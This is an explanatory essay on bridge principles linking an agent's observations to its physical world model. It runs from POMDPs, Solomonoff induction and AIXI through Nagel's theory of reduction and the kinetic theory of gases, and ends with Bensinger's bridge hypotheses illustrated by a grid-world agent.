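# Bridge principles between an agent's observations and its world model, and the problem of multiple realisability

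## The agent, its observations and its world model

A bridge principle is a rule that connects what an agent observes with what it takes the physical world to contain. An agent here is anything that receives data and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a trading program. Its data might be a grid of pixel values from a camera or, for a person, a patch of red. Physics describes the world in a different vocabulary, of particles, fields and voltages, which includes neither pixel values nor felt red. To test a physical theory against its own data, an agent needs a rule for getting from one vocabulary to the other. The idea goes back to the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, who used such rules to derive the laws of one theory from those of another.

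General rules of this kind are hard to state because a photodiode, a human retina and a simulated eye inside a computer can all produce an observation of light, yet have very little physically in common. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and many have taken it as a reason to abandon bridge principles altogether. Whether they are right depends partly on what an agent needs a bridge principle for, and the usual mathematics of rational agents obscures that need.

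### Beliefs and choices

Suppose a small robot has a light sensor that outputs one bit. When light hits the sensor, the voltage on one wire of the robot's chip rises, and in the dark it stays low. The robot's program receives a 1 or a 0, where 1 represents the observation "I see light". The robot also has a folding solar panel that it can open or leave shut.

Decision theory describes such a robot with very few ingredients. It has a set of actions, a ∈ {open, leave shut}, and a set of possible observations, o ∈ {0, 1}. An observation is a datum that the agent receives and updates on, in the agent's own internal format. For the robot that means the bit, and neither the daylight nor the voltage. The robot also entertains world models, which are hypotheses h about what the physical world contains and how it changes. A world model assigns values to quantities such as the voltage at a given point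 at a given time; these are its world-model variables. Before any data come in, the robot gives each hypothesis a prior probability P(h), and the priors sum to 1. When an observation arrives it revises them by Bayes' rule:

P(h | o) = P(o | h) P(h) / P(o)

It then picks the action with the highest expected utility, where u(a, h) measures how good the result of action a is if h is true:

choose the a that maximises Σₕ P(h | o) u(a, h)

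Suppose the robot starts out thinking daylight and darkness equally likely, and the sensor returns 1 with probability 0.95 in daylight and 0.10 in the dark. When the sensor returns 1, the robot's probability of daylight rises from 0.5 to 0.475/0.525, or about 0.905. If opening the panel gains one unit of energy in daylight and wastes one in the dark, opening it has an expected utility of about +0.81, against 0 for leaving it shut, so the robot opens it.

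All of this depends on the term P(o | h). Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that Bayesian testing works only if each hypothesis assigns definite probabilities to the observations. A hypothesis about photons and voltages assigns probabilities to photons and voltages, but not by itself to the agent's observations, so the example above simply stipulated the values 0.95 and 0.10.

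### The observation function

The standard model of an agent with imperfect senses makes the same stipulation openly. It is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot that has to find its way around an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. A POMDP consists of a set of world states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) for the chance that action a takes the world from state s to state s′, a reward function, a set of observations, and an observation function. In its simplest form the observation function is P(o | s), the probability of receiving observation o when the world is in state s. (Kaelbling and colleagues also let it depend on the last action.) The agent never sees s. It keeps a belief b,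 a probability for every state, and after each action and observation computes a new one:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

One of their simple examples shows what each part of the formula does. Four squares lie in a row, and the third is the goal. A step east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent west. If a step would take the agent into the wall at either end, it stays where it is. The agent begins with one third of its belief on each of squares 1, 2 and 4, and steps east. The transition function alone changes the belief across the four squares to 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. Then the agent receives the observation for an ordinary square. The observation function gives this observation probability 1 in squares 1, 2 and 4 and probability 0 in square 3, so the belief in square 3 drops to zero and the others scale up to 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After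 a second step east and the same observation, 0.736 of the belief is on square 4.

Without the table of ones and zeros, the agent could not have used the datum to update its belief, and it did not work out the table itself. Kaelbling and colleagues frame planning as a problem for an agent that already has "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", and the agent is given the observation function along with that model. This is sensible in engineering, where someone can put the robot in a known corridor a few hundred times, record what its camera reports, and fill in the frequencies. But that person can see both the robot's true location and its reading, while the robot only ever has the reading. The observation function is the bridge principle in the standard model, and a designer outside the agent has already built it.

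### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is an idealised method of prediction for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and no help from a designer. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that print strings of bits, and its data are the bits seen so far. Each program p gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is its description length in bits. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive this weight by treating all strings of some large length L as equally likely. A program of length ℓ can be padded out to length L in 2^(L−ℓ) ways, so its share of the 2^L strings is 2^(−ℓ). This is also the chance of typing the program by flipping a coin for every bit. To predict the next bits, the agent discards every program whose output disagrees with the data and combines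 the predictions of the rest according to their weights. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the bits come from any computable probability distribution, these predictions converge on the true probabilities. No computer can carry out the procedure exactly, because the sum runs over infinitely many programs, but a computer can approximate it from below.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, added actions to Solomonoff's method by combining its prior with sequential decision theory. The resulting agent, AIXI, takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs q that take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards. A program that reproduces the history so far keeps its weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), and the weight of any other program drops to zero. AIXI chooses the action that leads to the greatest expected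 total reward under these weights, up to some horizon. No other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, which is why Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat AIXI as a theoretical ceiling on machine intelligence. Like Solomonoff's method, AIXI is uncomputable. Its weights also depend on the reference machine that runs the programs. Switching machines changes every description length by at most a constant, the size of an interpreter, but Genewein and colleagues concede that this constant may matter in practice.

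These methods take in raw observations and need no table from a designer, but they still rely on bridge principles, which are now inside the hypotheses. An "environment", as Genewein and colleagues define it for AIXI, combines the way the world's state changes with the way the agent perceives that state. A program that simulated the robot's entire planet, atom by atom, would predict nothing about the robot's bits until someone added instructions for finding one wire in the simulation and printing a 1 when its voltage is high. Those instructions are a bridge principle. They are in the same string of code as the physics, and nothing marks where one ends and the other begins. AIXI doesn't need such a mark, because its only goal is reward, which arrives through the same channel as its observations. An agent whose goals concern the planet itself would need to know which part of the code describes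 the planet.

### The agent as part of the world

Solomonoff's inductor and AIXI both stand outside the world they predict. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, pictures a wall between agent and environment, with one slit that lets sensory data in and, for AIXI, a second that lets motor signals out. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and repeat a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is computing the player. This picture is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, as Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) observe in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, but it is false for a robot in a field.

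An embedded agent is part of the world it models. The light sensor is a piece of silicon, the memory that stores yesterday's bits is a pattern of electric charge, and the program that applies Bayes' rule runs on a chip that warms up as it works. A full world model assigns values to all of these, just as it does to the weather. Physical processes can also interfere with them by routes other than the official input. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that can repeatedly let an agent's memory grow for a while, cut off the most recent part and replace the last remaining observation with a different one. The agent doesn't detect the tampering because it checks only whether the recorded actions are ones it would have taken.

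Once the agent is inside the model, the gap between the two vocabularies becomes a type mismatch, in the programmer's sense. An observation is a symbol, 0 or 1, with no location or units, whereas the voltage V(x, t) is a quantity in volts at a point x and a time t. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent needs the probability of the symbol given the voltages, but the voltages by themselves determine only other physical quantities. Demski and Garrabrant, borrowing a phrase from the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, call this a type mismatch between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff". They mention one possible remedy, a separate "bridging hypothesis" that the agent can hold with more or less confidence, but wonder whether this is the right structure, since babies do not seem to learn that way. Soares notes that someone must first make sure the environment contains something corresponding to "turns" and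 "observations".

Most formal work on embedded agents addresses a different part of the problem, the agent's knowledge of its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) constructs agents that hold beliefs about whole universes containing themselves, and that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. This is an advance on AIXI, which cannot appear among its own hypotheses. But these agents still predict a stream of actions and percepts that is already in the agent's format. The physical model of Everitt and colleagues includes a hidden state s that can influence the agent's action a, but it also takes the probability of a percept e, P(e | s, a), as given. Orseau and Ring make a more radical proposal, in which the agent is just some bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems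 to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is of much use.

### From a voltage to "I see light"

Suppose the light-sensor robot has an excellent world model but no designer to ask. According to the model, the voltage on a certain wire is high. To conclude "I see light" from this, the robot has to know several other things.

- It has to know where "here" is. The model covers every wire on every chip in the world, and only one of them, at point x, feeds this robot's input. The part of a hypothesis that settles this is its locator.
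- It has to know when "now" is. Voltage varies continuously, while observations arrive one at a time, so the robot needs the moment tₙ at which the circuit samples the wire for the nth observation.
- It needs a threshold for "high", say 2 volts.
- It needs to know which bit goes with a high voltage. Plenty of circuits invert their signals.
- Finally, it has to take the resulting state of the chip as its own observing of a 1. The physical description ends with some charge on a wire. That this charge is the datum the robot updates on is a further claim.

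Put together, these make a bridge principle for one robot: the nth observation is 1 if V(x, tₙ) is above 2 volts, and 0 otherwise. The claim that daylight raises the voltage is no part of it. That is ordinary physics and belongs to the world model. The stipulated probability of 0.95 had run the two together, and they come apart like this, with v standing for the voltage, high or low:

P(o = 1 | daylight) = Σᵥ P(o = 1 | v) P(v | daylight)

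The first factor on the right is the bridge and the second is the physics. If we reverse the bridge, so that the robot pairs a low voltage with a 1, and keep the physics the same, the probability of a 1 becomes 0.05 in daylight and 0.90 in the dark. When the robot receives a 1, it now assigns daylight a probability of about 0.053 and expects to lose 0.89 units by opening the panel, so it keeps the panel shut. This is the opposite of what it did before, although the bit and the theory of light and silicon are unchanged.

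More bits will not necessarily reveal the mistake. If a robot has the inverted bridge and also wrongly believes that daylight lowers the voltage in its circuit, it expects exactly the same data as a correctly informed robot. Choosing between the two combinations of bridge and circuit belief therefore requires a criterion other than fit to the data.

The rule is also very narrow. If someone replaces the sensor with one that signals by a pulse of light in a glass fibre, or copies the robot's program onto another machine, the program may receive the same bits as before even though the rule about 2 volts at point x no longer applies. Does the robot need a new bridge principle for each new body, or does one rule cover them all? If one rule does, does it identify observations by their physical make-up, by their role in the robot's workings, or by a list of cases? What must a state of matter do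 to count as an observation of light, and how should an agent that is unsure divide its belief among the possible answers? Nagel raised an older version of these questions when he asked what it takes to derive one science from another. The questions also matter in practice for the robot, which has to decide whether to open the panel.

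## Ernest Nagel's account of reduction and its bridge principles

Physicists once faced a version of the robot's problem when they tried to explain heat. In the nineteenth century they had good laws about the temperature of gases, and they had Newton's mechanics, which describes masses, positions and forces. They suspected that a gas was a swarm of molecules obeying Newton's laws, but those laws contain no term for temperature. Ernest Nagel (1901–1985), a philosopher at Columbia University, used the way physicists connected the gas laws to mechanics as his model of how one science can explain another in *The Structure of Science* (1961).

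Ernest Nagel uses "reduction" to mean the explanation of a theory or a set of laws from one field by a theory usually devised for another. In his main example, the laws of heat are the reduced theory and the mechanics of molecules is the reducing theory.

### Why a derivation needs a bridge

Some reductions need no bridge principles. Galileo's law of falling bodies and Newton's theory of gravitation both describe distances, times and accelerations, so a physicist can compare them directly. Heat is harder to reduce, which Nagel illustrates with a man who has learned about temperature only by using a mercury thermometer. If someone tells this man that a substance melts at 15,000 degrees, he may call the statement meaningless, since mercury boils a little above 350 °C. He then learns in a physics course that electrical resistance and the current from a thermocouple also change with temperature,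 so they can be used to measure higher temperatures. But when he reads in a book on gases that temperature is the mean kinetic energy of molecules, he is more puzzled than before, because people who say that milk is at 10 °C may never have heard of molecules and are surely not talking about them.

The difficulty is logical, because a term generally can't appear in the conclusion of a valid deduction unless it appears in the premises. There are exceptions, but they don't help to derive laws about temperature. For example, "snow is white" entails "snow is white or the temperature is 300 kelvin", but any other statement could take the place of the one about temperature. If this kind of inference could establish a law about temperature, it could also establish the law's denial.

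Nagel therefore sets two formal conditions on a reduction when the reduced theory has terms that the reducing theory lacks. Connectability requires assumptions that link whatever each of these terms stands for with something that the reducing theory already describes. These assumptions are the bridge principles, which later writers mostly call "bridge laws". Derivability requires that all the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from the reducing theory and the bridge principles together. Connectability does not guarantee derivability, because a physicist might know exactly how temperature relates to molecular motion and still lack the assumptions about molecules needed to derive a law of heat.

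### The temperature of a gas

The law that Nagel derives is the Boyle–Charles law for an ideal gas:

pV = NkT

Here p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules and T the absolute temperature in kelvins. Boltzmann's constant, k, is about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

The mechanical side starts with a box of N tiny, perfectly elastic molecules, each of mass m. When a molecule moving at speed vₓ towards a wall bounces back, it gives the wall a momentum of 2mvₓ. In a box of length L it returns to the same wall every 2L/vₓ seconds, so it exerts an average force of mvₓ²/L. Dividing by the area of the wall and adding up all the molecules gives

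pV = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the molecules. If the molecules have no preferred direction, ⟨vₓ²⟩ is one third of ⟨v²⟩. The mean kinetic energy ⟨E⟩ is m⟨v²⟩/2, and so

pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩

So far this is all mechanics, together with a statistical assumption about how the molecules spread over the available positions and velocities. Temperature has not come into it. But both equations give a value for pV, and setting the two values equal gives

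(2/3)N⟨E⟩ = NkT, and therefore ⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the molecules have a mean kinetic energy of 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The last equation is the bridge principle that links temperature to the motion of the molecules. Neither the mechanics nor the gas law links them by itself. The calculation above found this equation by assuming the gas law, but a reduction has to derive the gas law. It starts from pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩, adds ⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT as a postulate, and substitutes to get pV = NkT. Nagel acknowledges that physicists arrive at the postulate by comparing the two equations for pV. They see that the gas law would follow if temperature were proportional to mean kinetic energy, and then postulate that it is.

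That looks like cheating, so it helps to have a reason for the bridge that doesn't start from the gas law. Tešić, in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, takes one from Richard Feynman's lectures. Two gases are in a cylinder, separated by a frictionless piston. The piston moves until the pressures are equal, but it still jiggles because the molecules strike it irregularly. If one gas has a few high-energy molecules and the other has many low-energy ones, the jiggling piston transfers energy from the first gas to the second until their mean kinetic energies match. In thermodynamics, two bodies have the same temperature once they have been in contact long enough to reach equilibrium. Equal temperatures therefore go with equal mean kinetic energies, whatever the gases are, and the factor (3/2)k only sets the size of a degree.

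Nagel puts more weight on what else the kinetic theory explains. If the gas law were its only consequence, the bridge would have no support beyond the evidence for that law, and the theory would be "dead wood from which only artificially suspended fruit could be gathered". Measuring the energy of a gas illustrates his worry. A litre of nitrogen at atmospheric pressure and 300 kelvin weighs about 1.14 grams, so it contains about 2.45 × 10²² molecules. From the pressure, the volume and this number, the kinetic equation gives a mean energy of 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules without a thermometer. Heating the gas and comparing the energy calculated from its pressure with a thermometer reading only tests the gas law again, though it may seem to check the bridge independently.

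The theory's many other consequences remove the suspicion. If the molecules have an appreciable size and attract one another, the same mechanics yields van der Waals' law, which fits real gases better than the Boyle–Charles law does. Physicists also get nearly the same figure for the number of molecules in a litre of gas under standard conditions whether they calculate it from thermal measurements, the jittering of small particles in a liquid (Brownian motion) or the structure of crystals. After the reduction, evidence for any one of these laws is indirect evidence for the others.

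### Meaning, convention or fact

Nagel allows that ⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT could be any of three kinds of statement. It might express a connection of meaning, which anyone who fully understood the word "temperature" could work out. It might be a convention, adopted to give a theoretical term some use in the laboratory. Or it might be a factual hypothesis, which needs evidence and could turn out false.

Nagel rejects the view that the bridge is true by virtue of meaning, since no textbook establishes it by analysing the word "temperature". He does not choose between convention and fact, because the same equation can be either, depending on how a physicist builds up the theory. If the equation linking temperature to mean kinetic energy is the only link between molecules and the laboratory, no experiment can test it, and it works as a convention. But a physicist can instead connect the theory to experiment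 through viscosity or the flow of heat, and calculate the mean kinetic energy from those. It is then a factual hypothesis that temperature is proportional to that energy.

Nagel argues that the dispute remains even if physicists now define temperature as mean kinetic energy. The Boyle–Charles law was about temperature in the old sense, fixed by thermometers and classical thermodynamics. To derive that law, a physicist still has to assume that bodies with a given temperature in the old sense have the corresponding temperature in the new one, and this assumption isn't true by definition. Without it, the physicist derives a sentence with the same wording as the Boyle–Charles law but a different meaning.

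Philosophers also dispute how strong the link has to be. Esfeld, Sachse and Soom set out the textbook version of Nagel's account in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*. In this version, every term F of the reduced theory needs a term P of the reducing theory such that a thing is F if and only if it is P. Nagel's own wording is looser and allows the physical state to be sufficient for the other state without always being necessary.

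A schematic case shows the reason for wanting a two-way link. Suppose the law to be derived is "every F is G", and the bridge runs only from P to F. The reducing theory may show that every P is G. That proves the law for those Fs that are also P but leaves it unproved for any others, and the objection from many realisers starts from this gap. The gas derivation avoids this problem because the bridge and the law both concern only ideal gases.

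Some philosophers ask for more than a two-way law and want an identity, so that temperature is mean kinetic energy rather than something that accompanies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* lists Lawrence Sklar and Kenneth Schaffner among those who favour lawlike connections or identities. Nagel wrote in 1970 that a bridge may state either an identity of properties or a lawful relation between the sets of things that the two terms apply to. *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann, 2010) defends Nagel's general approach and requires only a correlation that in fact holds.

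If light waves are electromagnetic waves, there is one kind of wave where physicists used to count two, and there is no further question of why the two always occur together. A mere correlation leaves that question open. But the gas law can be derived from either an identity or a correlation. The identity is needed to know how many kinds of thing there are, but not to derive laws or make predictions.

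### Corrected laws and changed meanings

Galileo's law gives a falling body a constant acceleration near the ground. According to Newton's theory, the acceleration decreases with distance from the Earth's centre, so a stone 100 metres up accelerates about 0.003 per cent less than one at ground level. The difference is too small to notice, but it makes the two theories inconsistent, so Newton's theory, if consistent, cannot entail Galileo's law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* recounts that several critics used this case against Nagel, who had presented it as a model of the easy kind of reduction. If strict derivability fails even in this case, it may hold in almost no others.

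Nagel answered in 1970 that the auxiliary assumptions of a derivation can include approximations. Schaffner had already proposed a more thorough repair in 1967, which was to derive a corrected version of the old theory instead of the original. The corrected version must stay close to the original but make better predictions in almost all cases, and it must show where the old theory went wrong and why it worked as well as it did. Schaffner's favourite example is the theory of light. Augustin Fresnel's laws give the strength of reflected and refracted light, and the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld derived slightly modified versions of them from Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism.

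Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues combine the two replies in what they call the generalised Nagel–Schaffner model. A scientist first adds auxiliary assumptions to the reducing theory to get a special version, such as the equation pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩. The scientist then uses bridge laws to replace its terms with those of the reduced theory, which gives a corrected version of the reduced theory. Finally, the scientist shows that the corrected version is "strongly analogous" to the original. Sahotra Sarkar, among others, has complained that this phrase is too vague. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues respond that the corrected theory must share all the essential terms of the original and fit the evidence at least as well.

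This seems a fair answer in Galileo's case, though it makes success in reduction partly a matter of degree. Reduction still needs bridge principles, because even a corrected law of heat contains the term "temperature", which does not appear in mechanics.

In *Explanation, reduction and empiricism* (1962), Paul Feyerabend argued that no formal account of reduction is possible for very general theories. He rejected the assumption that words keep their meaning when theories change. On his view, a term takes its meaning from the theory in which scientists use it, even when they use it to report observations. If so, "temperature" in a law derived from mechanics does not mean what it meant in the old law, so the old law itself has not been derived.

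Nagel had made nearly the same point about redefining temperature, and for him it was the reason a bridge is necessary. To reject that answer, Feyerabend has to maintain that the old meaning is no longer available to build a bridge from. This is hard to accept, because people still use thermometers to apply the word. His claim that meanings change also conflicts with his claim, shared with the other critics, that reduced theories are inconsistent with the theories that are supposed to entail them. If "acceleration" meant one thing to Galileo and another to Newton, their laws would not contradict each other. It is more believable to make the weaker claim that a new theory can change which procedures count as measuring a quantity, as in the example of the man with the mercury thermometer.

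Some philosophers of biology think that such repairs miss the point. According to *Why It Is Time to Move beyond Nagelian Reduction*, Nagel's account faced special obstacles in biology, concerning both the bridge laws and the laws to be derived. The generalised model does allow partial reductions, in which only some of a theory's laws are derived, and Schaffner has argued that these may be the best that biologists can achieve.

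### How a bridge carries evidence

If two theories describe the same gases, one would expect evidence for either to support the other. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2011), in *Confirmation and reduction*, set out to show that a reduction has this effect. They use the ordinary Bayesian notion of confirmation, on which evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable. Before the reduction, a chemical experiment that supports the kinetic theory leaves the probability of the gas law unchanged. After the reduction, a chain of dependence connects the kinetic theory to the gas law through the special version of the kinetic theory and the corrected gas law, so support for either the kinetic theory or the gas law raises the probability of the other.

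In their model, however, the bridge has no probability of its own. They assign the corrected law a probability of 1 if the kinetic equation, the special version of the kinetic theory, is true and 0 if it is false. Tešić objects that the law and the equation then entail each other, although reduction should run in one direction only, and that the two must always be equally probable. He repairs the model by adding the bridge as a separate hypothesis with a probability b. If the kinetic equation and the bridge are both true, the corrected law is certain. If either is false, the law may still hold for some other reason, with a smaller probability a.

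The formula is simple if we treat the kinetic theory and its gas equation as standing or falling together, and ignore the difference between the gas law and its corrected version:

change in P(gas law) = b(1 − a) × change in P(kinetic theory)

Suppose that a is 0.1, and that a chemical experiment raises the probability of the kinetic theory from 0.50 to 0.75. A physicist who gives the bridge a probability of 0.9 should then raise the probability of the gas law by about 0.20. The increase should be about 0.02 if the physicist gives the bridge a probability of 0.1, and zero if the physicist is certain that the bridge is false. Tešić's full formula has two more factors, which weaken the effect when a theory and its adjusted version fit loosely. He proves that, with everything else fixed, greater confidence in the bridge always increases the confirmation that passes between the two theories,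 in either direction.

His model also quantifies Nagel's worry about artificially suspended fruit. Suppose the kinetic theory and the bridge each start with a probability of 0.5, and *a* is still 0.1. A physicist who then learns only that the gas law is true should raise both probabilities to about 0.85. The law supports the two together and gives no reason to trust one more than the other. For that, the physicist needs evidence that bears on only one of them. Tešić mentions James Joule's experiments, which other philosophers have cited in support of the link between temperature and molecular energy. He also mentions experiments by Heinrich Hertz and Otto Wiener, which helped establish that the "light vector" of the old optics is the electric force of Maxwell's theory.

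### Carnap's and Hempel's versions

Nagel wrote in a tradition that began with the relation between theory and experience. In 1928 Rudolf Carnap tried to translate all scientific language into the language of immediate experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the derivation model of Nagel and Carl Hempel with Carnap's view at the time, which was that one thing reduced to others if every statement about it could be translated into a statement about them. A successful translation would have made bridge principles unnecessary, because a statement about electrons would already have been a complicated statement about experiences. Nagel thought all the available evidence was against defining scientific terms in this way.

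Carnap also came to hold, in later work including *Philosophical Foundations of Physics* (1966), that theoretical terms such as "electron" and "electromagnetic field" have no complete definition in observable terms. Correspondence rules connect some of these terms to things people can observe or measure, and the others get their empirical content indirectly, through the laws of the theory. One of his examples links an electromagnetic oscillation of a certain frequency with a visible greenish-blue colour. Another is the rule that the temperature of a gas, as measured by a thermometer, is proportional to the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Nagel treated this rule as a bridge between two theories, and Carnap also treated it as a bridge between theory and measurement.

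Hempel called such links "bridge principles" in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966). He divided a theory into internal principles, which describe its hidden entities and the laws they obey, and bridge principles, which connect these with phenomena that scientists already know how to describe. These descriptions need not be limited to raw observations. They can use terms such as "temperature" and "pressure", which earlier theories had helped to shape, because scientists understood these terms before anyone proposed the kinetic theory.

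Hempel (1958) had earlier raised a puzzle about the purpose of theories and bridge principles, which he called the theoretician's dilemma. A successful theory leads from some observations to others, with bridge principles at each end, so it seems we could state the direct connection between the observations and discard the theory. Part of Hempel's answer was that theories also support inductive inferences, which the direct connection would lose. Whether an agent could discard the theory depends on its goals. AIXI only maximises reward, so it could rely on the direct connection, but an agent with goals about the external world would still need the theory.

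### From theories to an agent's data

Nagel argues that linking one theory to another requires a bridge, and his argument also applies to an agent that has to link its data to a theory. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could predict the future in every detail because it knew the position and momentum of every particle and all the forces between them. Nagel replies that if this intelligence reasons by logic, it cannot reach any conclusion whose terms are missing from its premises. It could calculate where every molecule in a room will be tomorrow, but it would need a further assumption to say how warm the room will be. For the same reason, the light-sensor robot could not deduce its next bit from a complete simulation of its planet alone.

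Nagel's distinction between convention and fact takes more care to apply to the robot. An engineer chose to let a high voltage stand for a 1 and could have chosen the reverse. The robot did not make that choice, so for it the encoding is a fact about its own chip that it can get wrong. The robot also resembles the physicist who has only one link between molecules and the laboratory. As long as all its data come through a single sensor, it can test its bridge principle only together with its beliefs about the circuit.

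Derivability takes a different form for the robot. A physicist who proposes a bridge for temperature is trying to derive the gas law. The robot receives a sequence of bits, such as 1, 0, 1, and there may be no exact law of bits for it to derive. It needs a probability for each datum, so it judges a bridge by how well the bridge and the physics together predict the data. A one-way rule from voltages to bits is enough for this. The robot can use Bayes' rule to infer the probable voltage from the bit it has received, even if several different voltages would have produced the same bit.

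The temperature bridge also applies to any ideal gas, anywhere and at any time. The robot's bridge has to specify one wire and one moment, so it needs a locator, which Nagel's account does not include. He did not need one because the observations he had in mind were public. His examples of observation statements include reports that there was a total eclipse in Brazil in 1919 and that someone turned on a switch in his office when the room temperature fell to 50 °F, and he warns against equating such statements with reports of private sense data. They are already about physical objects, and other people can check them. An engineer can likewise put a voltmeter on the robot's wire and compare the reading with the bit. But the robot can consult the voltmeter only by receiving more bits, which also need a bridge.

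Nagel comes closest to discussing an agent's own data in a short passage on headaches. He argues that if physiologists discover the exact conditions under which headaches occur, they will have found out when, as a matter of contingent fact, people have headaches. They will not have shown that headaches are illusory or that the word "headache" means a state of the brain. Physiologists can discover these conditions by examining many people's brains and asking each person whether their head hurts. A patient who reads the finished theory still has to work out which of the brains it describes is her own.

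## Bridge hypotheses: how an agent connects data to a model

An artificial agent can be in the same position as the patient with the headache. It may have an excellent theory of circuits and still not know which circuit carries its own data or how that circuit encodes them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first wrote about this problem on Facebook. Rob Bensinger turned his notes into a series of posts for the forum LessWrong, starting with *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013).

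Bensinger proposes that an agent should treat its bridge principle like its physics, as a belief with a probability that evidence can raise or lower. A bridge principle held this way is a bridge hypothesis. The posts offer no algorithm and describe the problem as open, but their main example is detailed enough to calculate with.

### Cai's nine tiles

Cai is an imaginary agent whose only data are colours, which arrive in groups of four. So far it has received cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta; then cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow; then cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta; then cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow again. It has to predict the next group.

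Cai starts out believing that it lives in a closed grid of 3×3 tiles. Each tile is white, black or grey, and its next state depends only on its present state and on the tiles directly above, below, left and right of it. Cai thinks it is the black tile in the centre. That tile has only four neighbours, so Cai conjectures that each colour in a group comes from one of them, in the order south, west, north, east.

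Hypothesis A has a simple bridge. A black neighbour looks cyan, a white one yellow and a grey one magenta. Its physics is more complicated:

- A grey tile and a white tile next to it exchange shades.
- But a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey tile on the other turns black.
- A black tile between two white tiles turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B keeps only the first of these laws but needs a more complicated bridge. The colours match the shades as before, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black.

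Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colours. The reader can check this by treating the exchange law as turning a grey tile white and each of its white neighbours grey. The bottom row is black throughout, and the table lists the other tiles around Cai that are not white.

| Step | Cai's colours (S, W, N, E) | Tiles under A | Tiles under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta | east grey | east grey |
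| 2 | cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow | north-east grey | north-east grey |
| 3 | cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta | east grey, north black | east and north grey |
| 4 | cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow | north-east grey | north-east and north-west grey |
| 5 | still to come | east grey, north black | east, north and west grey |

The odd observation is the cyan Cai sees to the north at step 3. According to A, the northern tile turned black, whereas according to B, it turned grey and Cai saw it wrongly. By step 4 the hypotheses differ about a corner tile that Cai cannot see, and at step 5 they differ about what Cai will see. A predicts cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta, and B predicts cyan, magenta, cyan, magenta.

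### Physics bits and bridge bits

A full hypothesis is therefore a pair, a physics m and a bridge β. Neither predicts any colours without the other. Let o stand for the data so far, s for a possible history of the grid, and β(o | s) for the probability of those data given that history. The likelihood of the pair is

P(o | m, β) = Σₛ β(o | s) P(s | m)

This is the same division into bridge and physics as in the robot's light sensor, but now the agent is uncertain about both factors. It also needs a prior. Bensinger asks for simple physics and simple bridges without giving a formula. The most direct way to make his request exact is to borrow Solomonoff's weights and add up the two description lengths:

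P(m, β) ∝ 2^(−(physics bits + bridge bits))

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose A's physics takes 30 bits to describe and its bridge takes 5, for a total of 35, while B's take 18 and 14, for a total of 32. B is three bits shorter, so it starts out 2³ = 8 times as probable as A. Both give the first sixteen colours a probability of 1, so observing them leaves the odds at 8 to 1 in favour of B.

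At step 5 Cai sees cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta. A gives this observation a probability of 1. B as stated rules it out, but suppose B's 14-bit bridge hypothesis also allows for a small fault in Cai's sight, so that a grey tile to the west looks yellow one time in sixteen. B then gives the observation a probability of 1/16. The odds were 8 to 1 for B, and dividing them by 16 makes them 2 to 1 for A. Cai therefore changes its beliefs about both its physics and its own eyesight.

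The simple sum gives a bit of bridge the same weight as a bit of physics, though probability theory doesn't require this. Bensinger worries in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014) that a designer might penalise one kind of hypothesis too much relative to the other. The choice of weights affects whether A or B leads in the example. If each bridge bit counts double, A's total is 40 and B's is 46, so A leads by 64 to 1 before step 5. If bridge bits don't count at all, B leads by 4,096 to 1.

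### An apricot and a world of colours

Bensinger points out that if an agent penalises complicated bridges too little, it can believe that the universe consists of a single apricot. The physics of this universe is trivial, and a separate bridge links each atom of the apricot to one of the agent's experiences. Such bridges can fit any data, since together they only list the data.

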